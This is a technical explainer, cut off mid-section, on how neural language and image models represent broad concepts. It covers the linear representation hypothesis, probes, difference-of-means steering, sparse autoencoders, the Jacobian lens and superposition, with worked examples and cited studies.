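# How language and image models represent broad concepts: persons, justice, toxicity, artistic style, scientific phenomena and relations

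## What it means for a network to represent a concept

A neural network represents a concept when part of its internal activity carries information about that concept and the rest of the network uses this information to produce an output. The concept can be as narrow as a particular bridge or as broad as justice, and the network may write text, recognise pictures or generate them. The patterns of activity form during training, as an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. Interpretability researchers then try to find these patterns.

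Machine-learning engineers often use "representation" more loosely, to mean any internal state of a network, as Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense, a language model trivially represents justice, since it computes something whenever justice comes up. Under the stricter definition, experiments can test whether it does. An *activation* is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes at some layer while processing an input. A *concept* is a category or idea that people can name, and a *feature* is a property of the input that the model tracks internally. A concept such as toxicity may correspond to one feature, several, or none.

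### Transformers, CLIP and diffusion models

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models, among them OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that also encodes the token's place in the sequence. From there on every position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow one such vector through the network. It passes through a stack of blocks, and in each block an attention layer and then a small network of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, read the vector $h$ and add something to it:

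$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

Information moves between positions only in the attention layers. Each attention head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the vector at the current position. The token "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text is about loans or fishing. If "water" and "mud" came earlier, attention heads can copy information from them, which shifts the vector at "bank" towards the riverside meaning. After the last block, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

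The stream's content therefore changes with depth. Anthropic's 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that the stream encodes little more than the current token's identity at the first layer, and that the upcoming output replaces abstract concepts in the last few. Broad concepts should mostly appear in the layers between, and they do. In one 28-layer model, researchers could read and alter traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy best at layer 15.

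*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects pictures with words. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between matching images and texts and lowers it between mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" therefore end up with similar vectors. This means CLIP can classify an image by encoding the names of the candidate classes and picking the one whose vector is nearest to the image's. With this method, CLIP matched an older classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet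 benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training examples.

A diffusion model generates pictures. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The prompt enters through a text encoder, and early systems used the one from CLIP. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) linked the encoder to the image network by cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the prompt. Each region of the image therefore takes in a weighted mix of the prompt's word vectors. Some newer generators, such as the Qwen-Image family examined in *Text Template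 Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), instead process text and image tokens together in one joint attention step.

Most generators also exaggerate the prompt's effect. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes the usual device, classifier-free guidance, which combines the noise prediction for the prompt $c$ with the prediction for an empty prompt $\varnothing$. In its common form,

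$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the guidance scale. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values push the picture further towards whatever the prompt names.

### Features as directions

The simplest home for a concept would be a single *neuron*, one hidden unit with one activation value at each position. Individual neurons often take part in many unrelated features, though, because a network may store more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), so most researchers look for directions that run across many neurons at once. The *linear representation hypothesis* says that this is how networks encode features. An activation vector $h$ is approximately a sum of feature strengths times directions:

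$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is its strength in the current input. Most strengths are at or near zero. Beckmann and Queloz compare the strengths to sliders. A sentence about the tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak of the Matterhorn would raise the sliders for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks together, and possibly one for the Matterhorn itself.

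A *concept vector* is a direction $v$ that researchers take to stand for a named concept. If the hypothesis holds, they can estimate how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$ from the projection $v \cdot h$, with some error from overlap with other directions, and they can strengthen the concept by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Linear probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from activations, use the projection, while steering uses the addition.

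Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on which version is meant. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version looks false, because studies have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and token positions arranged in concentric shells in a recurrent network. Counterexamples like these can't refute the weak version, because it allows some features to be nonlinear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses, which seems right.

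Lee and colleagues propose to state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. A feature $y(x)$ is then linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict it well enough on average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. This may look like pedantry, but the choice of feature can decide the result. In a small GPT-style model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece or your piece", on the same model, reached 99%. The board was linearly encoded all along, in terms that the experimenters had not thought of first.

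Accounts also differ on what the strengths $a_i$ measure. On the slider picture, they measure how much of the feature the input has. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a concept as a hidden variable behind the text, such as its tense, sentiment or topic. It derives that a next-token predictor's representation approximately mixes the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, $\log p(z_i \mid x)$. A value of zero then means that the concept is certainly present, because $\log 1 = 0$, whereas on the slider picture zero means that it is absent. The derivation assumes that the text almost fully determines which concepts are behind it. This is plausible for tense but much less so for justice, where two careful readers can disagree about the same passage.

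### Four senses of "higher-order"

People call a concept higher-order for at least four reasons. One is *invariance*, which means that the same internal feature responds to a photo, a drawing and the written name of the same thing. In a well-known example, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) that responds to images of the Golden Gate Bridge and to various descriptions of it in different languages.

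*Composition* means that a network builds a feature out of simpler ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses the standard example of image classifiers, in which early layers can detect edges, while later layers respond to parts of objects and to larger structures in the scene.

A concept can also be a *group or region* of features. In the circle of weekdays, for example, each day is a point and the concept "day of the week" is the whole circle, which requires at least two directions.

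Finally there are *relations* between features, and here the plain sum runs into difficulty. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts, so adding up one vector per concept gives the same total for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the point with digits, where a plain sum cannot distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Their remedy is to bind each item (a filler, $f$) to its position or grammatical slot (a role, $r$) before adding:

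$$h = f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Swapping actor and chef now changes the result. Zhang and McCoy fitted linearly transformed encodings of this kind to the sentence vectors of six models. The fit accounted for over 90% of the variance in three models built to encode text as single vectors, and for over 60% in three language models. All the sentences followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so these results are evidence about very simple relations.

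A concept can be higher-order in one of these senses without being so in the others. The bridge feature is among the most invariant researchers have found, but it refers to a single object. A detector that combines edges into a wheel might respond only to wheels seen from the side, so it would be composed but not very invariant. Zhang and McCoy also studied small networks that copy or reverse strings of symbols. These networks represent a relation, since they encode which symbol is in which position, but their vocabulary has only 20 entries. Saying that a model has a higher-order concept of justice could mean any of four things, each of which needs a different experiment: that one direction responds to trials, queue-jumping and stolen wages alike, that the model builds the concept from features for harm and blame, that justice occupies a region, or that the model relates offences to fitting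 penalties.

### Three grades of evidence

A brain state that occurs whenever a person sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in bad light, and it also correlates with a certain pattern of reflected light. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes such a state represent dogs, rather than either dogs or dimly lit horses. Landau and Keren apply this "disjunction problem" to neural networks and conclude that correlation alone cannot determine what an activation represents.

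Most accounts of representation consider how the system uses its internal state. Harding requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so enable robust behaviour, and that the state help cause that behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish representations as information, as usable and as used, and decline to call any of these levels more correct than another. These accounts suggest three grades of experimental evidence: decoding, intervention and transfer.

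*Decoding* means that researchers can read the concept from the activations. It is the weakest grade because something can carry information about a thing without representing it. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent the ink to anyone who navigates by it.

Image generators seem to leave some of the information in a text encoder's output unused. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder's vector for each word of a prompt with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. These averages contain no information about the other words in the prompt. Three diffusion models still produced images about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, as judged by a vision-language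 model, even for prompts that depend on which colour belongs to which object. This shows that the generators can do without the contextual information, though they may still use it when it is available. Even so, finding "white goes with the upper box" in the text encoder's output with a probe would have told us little about how the image was generated.

*Intervention* means that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the way we would predict from the concept. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge feature, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." The change has to match the prediction, because damaging almost any active part of a network will alter its output somehow. Harding imagines a model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because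 it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the activation to represent a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

*Transfer* means that both results hold in new contexts, such as other wordings, languages, image styles or tasks. Many findings weaken when tested this way. For example, GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. Lee and colleagues note that its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

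A representation can pass a decoding test and still fail a transfer test. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 passages about courts and fairness, all of which happen to contain the word "justice", and 1,000 passages about cooking. They find a direction in a language model's activations that separates the two sets perfectly, but it responds only to the word. Accuracy on these passages can't reveal the problem, because every passage about justice contains the word and no cooking passage does. New passages would reveal it, because the detector would respond to a passage about Mr Justice Hall ordering soup but miss one about a foreman who docks a worker's pay for the foreman's own mistake, as well as a German essay about *Gerechtigkeit* (justice).

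An intervention might not catch the error if the researchers predicted only that the model would talk more about justice, since adding the direction could well make it write "justice" more often. The same experiment would probably have failed if they had predicted that the model would judge the foreman more harshly.

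## How researchers find a concept inside a model

In most methods, researchers collect texts that express a concept and texts that don't, run both groups through the model, and look for a direction that separates the two groups' activations. Two other methods need no examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts, which someone then has to name, and the Jacobian lens translates an activation into words that that activation makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers can test a direction found by any of these methods by intervening on the model, usually with steering or patching.

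### Contrast sets and difference of means

A contrast set is a pair of input groups that ideally differ only in the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses one for fear of marriage, built from 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Each prompt asked the model for its thoughts on a statement, and half of the prompts first told it to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers then recorded the residual stream at one position near the end of each prompt. Most studies use the last token, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does, because attention can bring information from the whole prompt to that position.

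The simplest way to get a concept vector from these recordings is to subtract one group's average from the other's:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ holds the activations for texts with the concept and $H^-$ those for texts without it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were $(4, 1)$ for $H^+$ and $(1, 2)$ for $H^-$. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector $(3, -1)$. The point halfway between the two averages, $(2.5, 1.5)$, has a projection of $3 \times 2.5 - 1.5 = 6$, which is a natural threshold. A new activation of $(4, 2)$ scores $3 \times 4 - 2 = 10$, so it counts as having the concept.

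This method relies on all other differences between the groups averaging out. Any differences that remain become part of the vector. Suppose a third number tracks passage length, and the concept passages happen to be longer, giving averages of $(4, 1, 5)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$. The vector becomes $(3, -1, 3)$ and the threshold rises to 16.5. A very long passage without the concept, at $(1, 2, 9)$, scores 28 and counts as positive only because of its length.

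Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing better comparisons. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives a concept's vector from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracts the average vector for 100 other concepts in the same prompt. This removes the part of the vector that comes from the request itself. In the fear-of-marriage set, only one half of the prompts contains an instruction to play a role, so the resulting vector could partly represent role-playing.

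### Trained probes

A linear probe uses the same labelled activations but learns its direction $w$ by gradient descent. It converts the projection into a probability, $p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$, and training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true labels $y$ (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

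The probe only has to separate the two groups, so it may give weight to numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. For example, if the first number in an activation is the concept's strength plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Its direction, $(1, -1)$, detects the concept well but makes a poor steering vector, because the concept itself lies along $(1, 0)$.

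Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To make the contrast sets, they took 30,000 short templates from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and had GPT-4o write a pair of examples for each one they used. The two examples had the same sentence structure, but only one expressed the concept. From one template, GPT-4o wrote "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for its absence. The researchers then had GPT-4o relabel all the examples using a second prompt, which had produced labels that matched human labels more than 90% of the time, and kept only the pairs with opposite labels. This left 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept.

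The probes worked in seven models from three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). In Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was 81% accurate at the first layer, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at the last.

A common objection to such results is that the probe may have learned the concept from the dataset instead of detecting one that the model already represents. Researchers test for this with control tasks. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and on activations from random tokens, and accuracy fell to about 50% in both cases. By itself this rules out little, because a classifier trained on random labels should score about 50% on real ones whatever its inputs contain. Their other control, a much smaller probe, was more informative because such a probe has little capacity to learn a complicated concept itself. They compressed the activations so that the probe had only 40 adjustable numbers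 instead of 4,096, and it still reached 75–84% accuracy in the three layers of Llama-3-8B that they tested.

However, neither control shows that the model's processing produced the information the probe uses. When the researchers averaged the token vectors before any layer had processed them, a probe on the average was 87% accurate. These vectors contain no context, so a probe can classify most short passages from their words alone.

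To separate the two explanations, Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 50 stories per concept with GPT-4o's help. Each story had 32 sentences, and only the two that linked its three paragraphs expressed the concept. The output of a probe on the latest token's activation rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below 0.5 elsewhere. A probe on the average activation of all the tokens so far did not follow these changes. This is decent evidence that the model tracks the concept as it reads, although an average over only the current sentence would have been a stronger comparison. The training and test examples for the original probes came from the same generator, so the accuracies above may not hold for human-written text.

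### The MIT and UC San Diego method

In February 2026, a team from MIT, UC San Diego and the University of Pennsylvania published a method in *Science* that extracts concept vectors with a nonlinear predictor. An earlier version, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, sets out the algorithm, a *recursive feature machine*. At each layer, the machine learns to predict a text's label from its activation $h$, by comparing $h$ with every training example $h_i$:

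$$f(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(h, h_i), \qquad K_M(h, h') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(h - h')^{\top} M (h - h')}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ come from regression, $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts in the comparison. At first $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. After fitting $f$, the algorithm finds the gradient of $f$ at each example, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and builds a new matrix from the gradients:

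$$M \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The algorithm now gives more weight to directions that influenced the prediction and fits $f$ again. After several rounds, the researchers take the top eigenvector of $M$, roughly the direction that most affects the prediction, as that layer's concept vector. To steer the model, they add each layer's vector to the activations at that layer. To detect the concept, they project activations onto the vectors from all layers and train a final predictor on the results.

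The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, personas and fondness for particular places. To find the concept "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. When they strengthened that concept and asked a model about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth from Apollo 17, it answered as a conspiracy theorist would. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, and that the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. The researchers could test only open models, and found the newer and larger ones easier to steer.

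The nonlinear step seems to add little to detection. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers, the full method scored 93.8% with Llama-3.1-8B in the 2025 version, and ordinary logistic regression, also combined across layers, scored 93.5%. When Beaglehole and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to judge the same texts, it scored 65.2%, so almost all of the advantage over the prompted judge came from using the activations.

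Steering with these vectors is also sensitive to which token the activations come from. Every prompt in the Llama experiments ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only which of the four they took activations from. With the first token, they could steer the model towards 74.5% of the fears and 72.5% of the moods. With the third, which the *Science* study had used, they could steer it towards 10.3% of the fears and 99.0% of the moods. Across all 512 concepts, steering with the third token worked for 49.3%. Choosing the token with the most attention to the concept instruction at each layer raised this to 78.2%, and further changes to the labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95%. So a search for a concept may fail because researchers took activations from the wrong token.

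### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

The methods above can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

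The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds $\lambda$ for each active feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a reconstruction with an error of 2 and 40 active features totals $2 + 4 = 6$, while a rougher one with an error of 4 and 10 active features totals $4 + 1 = 5$, so training pushes the SAE toward the rougher one. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 with about 131,000 features each, of which only about ten were active at a time.

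Researchers hope that a dictionary trained under this pressure will contain directions that people can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the training objective doesn't refer to human concepts. Liu and colleagues object that without a theory connecting the strengths $z$ to concepts, researchers have no principled way to test whether a feature has captured one. They instead make an autoencoder estimate the log-probabilities of concepts, and they report better results than SAEs in tests that include 113 datasets. The dictionary may also be incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. And a dictionary may spread a broad concept over several entries, so it is unclear whether researchers should study single entries or groups of them.

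Researchers usually use another language model to name features, because there are thousands of them. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and prompt the model to describe what the passages have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the approach to a 2023 OpenAI project by Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe over 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only a small fraction of the neurons scored 0.8 or more.

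Even those descriptions were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 on newly written sentences. On average, a neuron activated for 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

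The scoring had missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong passages all contain "2000", which fits the description, so they can't reveal the mistake. Even if one passage in a hundred contained "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages did would be about 5%.

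These results are about single neurons in an old model, described by an early GPT-4, so they aren't direct evidence of how good current labels are. Researchers have since largely moved to SAE features and to tests that use contrasting passages or check a feature's effect on the output. But Feldhus and Kopf found in late 2025 that most automated scores were still correlational.

### The Jacobian lens

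The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids separate labels by using the model's own vocabulary. It rests on a simple measurement. If we change an activation at layer $\ell$ very slightly, the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones change too. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. In any one prompt, it partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

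$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s,\; u \ge s}{\text{mean}}\;\; \frac{\partial\, h^{\text{last}}_{u}}{\partial\, h^{\ell}_{s}}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $s$ is the position of the changed activation, and $u$ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final steps, where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a vector into scores for tokens:

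$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make more likely at some point. For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither number appeared in the output.

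An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly, without the Jacobian. This works in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different form. The tuned lens fits a map for each layer but trains it to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so it could have one for "justice" if that word is a token, but "presumption of innocence" would require extending the method. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It can also miss properties that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. A word's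 absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Steering and patching

After a direction passes a decoding test, researchers still need to intervene on it to test whether the model uses it. Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. *Ablation* removes the concept by subtracting the projection of $h$ onto $v$, giving $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ when $v$ has length 1. With an SAE, researchers can set one feature's strength to a fixed value, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. All three methods assume that the chosen direction contains the concept and little else.

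Steering has no visible effect when the strength $\alpha$ is too small, and the model stops answering the question when $\alpha$ is too large. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage", a useful warning because a steered model is in a state that ordinary text might never produce.

*Activation patching* instead copies a value from one run of the model into another. Huang and colleagues used it for their second test of GPT-4's explanations. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a neuron conveys the year, replacing its value with the one it had for a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had this effect. A single neuron may hold too little of the information, and Huang and colleagues suspected that more distributed units would do better. Researchers can also patch many components in turn to map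 a circuit, the set of parts that together cause a behaviour.

Copying a whole activation moves every concept in it at once. The Anthropic researchers exchanged just two. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. With the lens vectors for the original and the replacement as the columns of a matrix $V$, they computed

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

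where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ holds the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation. After the swap, the model reported "Rugby".

Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors, of the "Tell me about" kind, into two parts and repeated the experiment with each. The part that a few lens vectors could express accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector. Most of a concept vector may therefore have little to do with naming the concept, though it could still matter for other tasks.

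### Simple baselines against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples of each concept, and the detection test included passages that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

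| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

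The SAEs did badly at detection, but the last two rows suggest that this was mainly because of the automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They also note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss high-level abstractions, so the benchmark is a limited test of concepts like justice. The word counter's score is a problem for every method in the table, because it shows that GPT-4o-mini's examples were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

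Better labels did not improve steering in AxBench, but they did in a later reply by Jørgensen and Hansen. They labelled SAE features with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still less well than prompting.

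This comparison favours SAEs more than AxBench did, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then tested every method on them. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels. Their result shows that some SAE features have strong and predictable effects on what a model writes. A researcher who has a particular concept in mind and labelled examples of it should probably still try the difference of means first.

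## Whether a broad concept is one feature, a group or a region

A sparse autoencoder could store "elephant" as one entry in its dictionary, or it could represent every elephant by combining entries for "animal", "grey" and "large". Both versions can rebuild the same activation, but the second has no elephant entry to delete if someone wants to remove the concept, and deleting "grey" would also affect other grey things, such as battleships.

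There are at least four accounts of what a broad concept is inside a model:

- One direction. There is a vector $v$ such that $v \cdot h$ is above some threshold whenever the text is about elephants, in any context, and below it otherwise.
- A family of narrower features. The model has separate directions for, say, zoo elephants, the ivory trade and Hannibal's army, and the concept is present when any of them is active.
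- A subspace or region. The concept is a set $R$ of activation vectors, and it is present when $h$ lies inside $R$. The set may be flat, have flat sides, or curve like the circle of weekdays. "Animal, grey and large" is a region with flat sides, because $h$ has to pass a threshold along each of three directions.
- A pattern over neurons. The concept is a list of neurons, together with the activations they have when it is present.

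These accounts overlap mathematically. A direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, and every activation in an MLP's hidden layer is a pattern over its neurons, so the last account is informative only if its list of neurons is fairly short. The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about odd cases, such as a story about a pink elephant the size of a mouse. If the model has one direction for elephants, it should be active at close to full strength. If the model has only animal, grey and large, the rest of the network should process the story much like one about a pink mouse. A family might not respond to this elephant at all if none of its members covers fantasy. If the concept is a short list of neurons, switching them off should damage the model's answers about this elephant but not about mice.

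### Superposition

Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, but the early results were discouraging. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

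The leading explanation was superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, in size. A network could therefore give a separate direction to far more than 4,096 features and put up with some interference. If $k$ unrelated features are active at strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature will be off by roughly

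$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 40 active features, the error is about 0.1, which is easy to tell apart from a true reading of 1. With 4,000, the error is about 1, so the reading is useless. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible cause of it. A network with two neurons and two features could store the features along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons would then help represent both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Or a neuron might track a single property that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics could see a neuron that tracks entropy respond to both heating and the mixing of two gases, and conclude that it tracked two unrelated properties.

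### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers turned to SAEs largely to undo superposition, but whether an SAE represents a concept such as "elephant" as one feature depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher picks. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per active entry, describing an elephant as animal, grey and large incurs a penalty of 0.3, while using a dedicated elephant entry incurs 0.1. Training therefore favours the dedicated entry once the dictionary has space for it and elephants come up often enough. This leads to *feature splitting*, in which one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a single animal entry might become separate entries for elephants, parrots and carp.

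*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose that the model represents an elephant as $v_{\text{animal}} + v_{\text{elephant}}$. An SAE with an entry for each direction needs two active entries to rebuild this. It can save one by learning

$$u = v_{\text{animal}} + v_{\text{elephant}}$$

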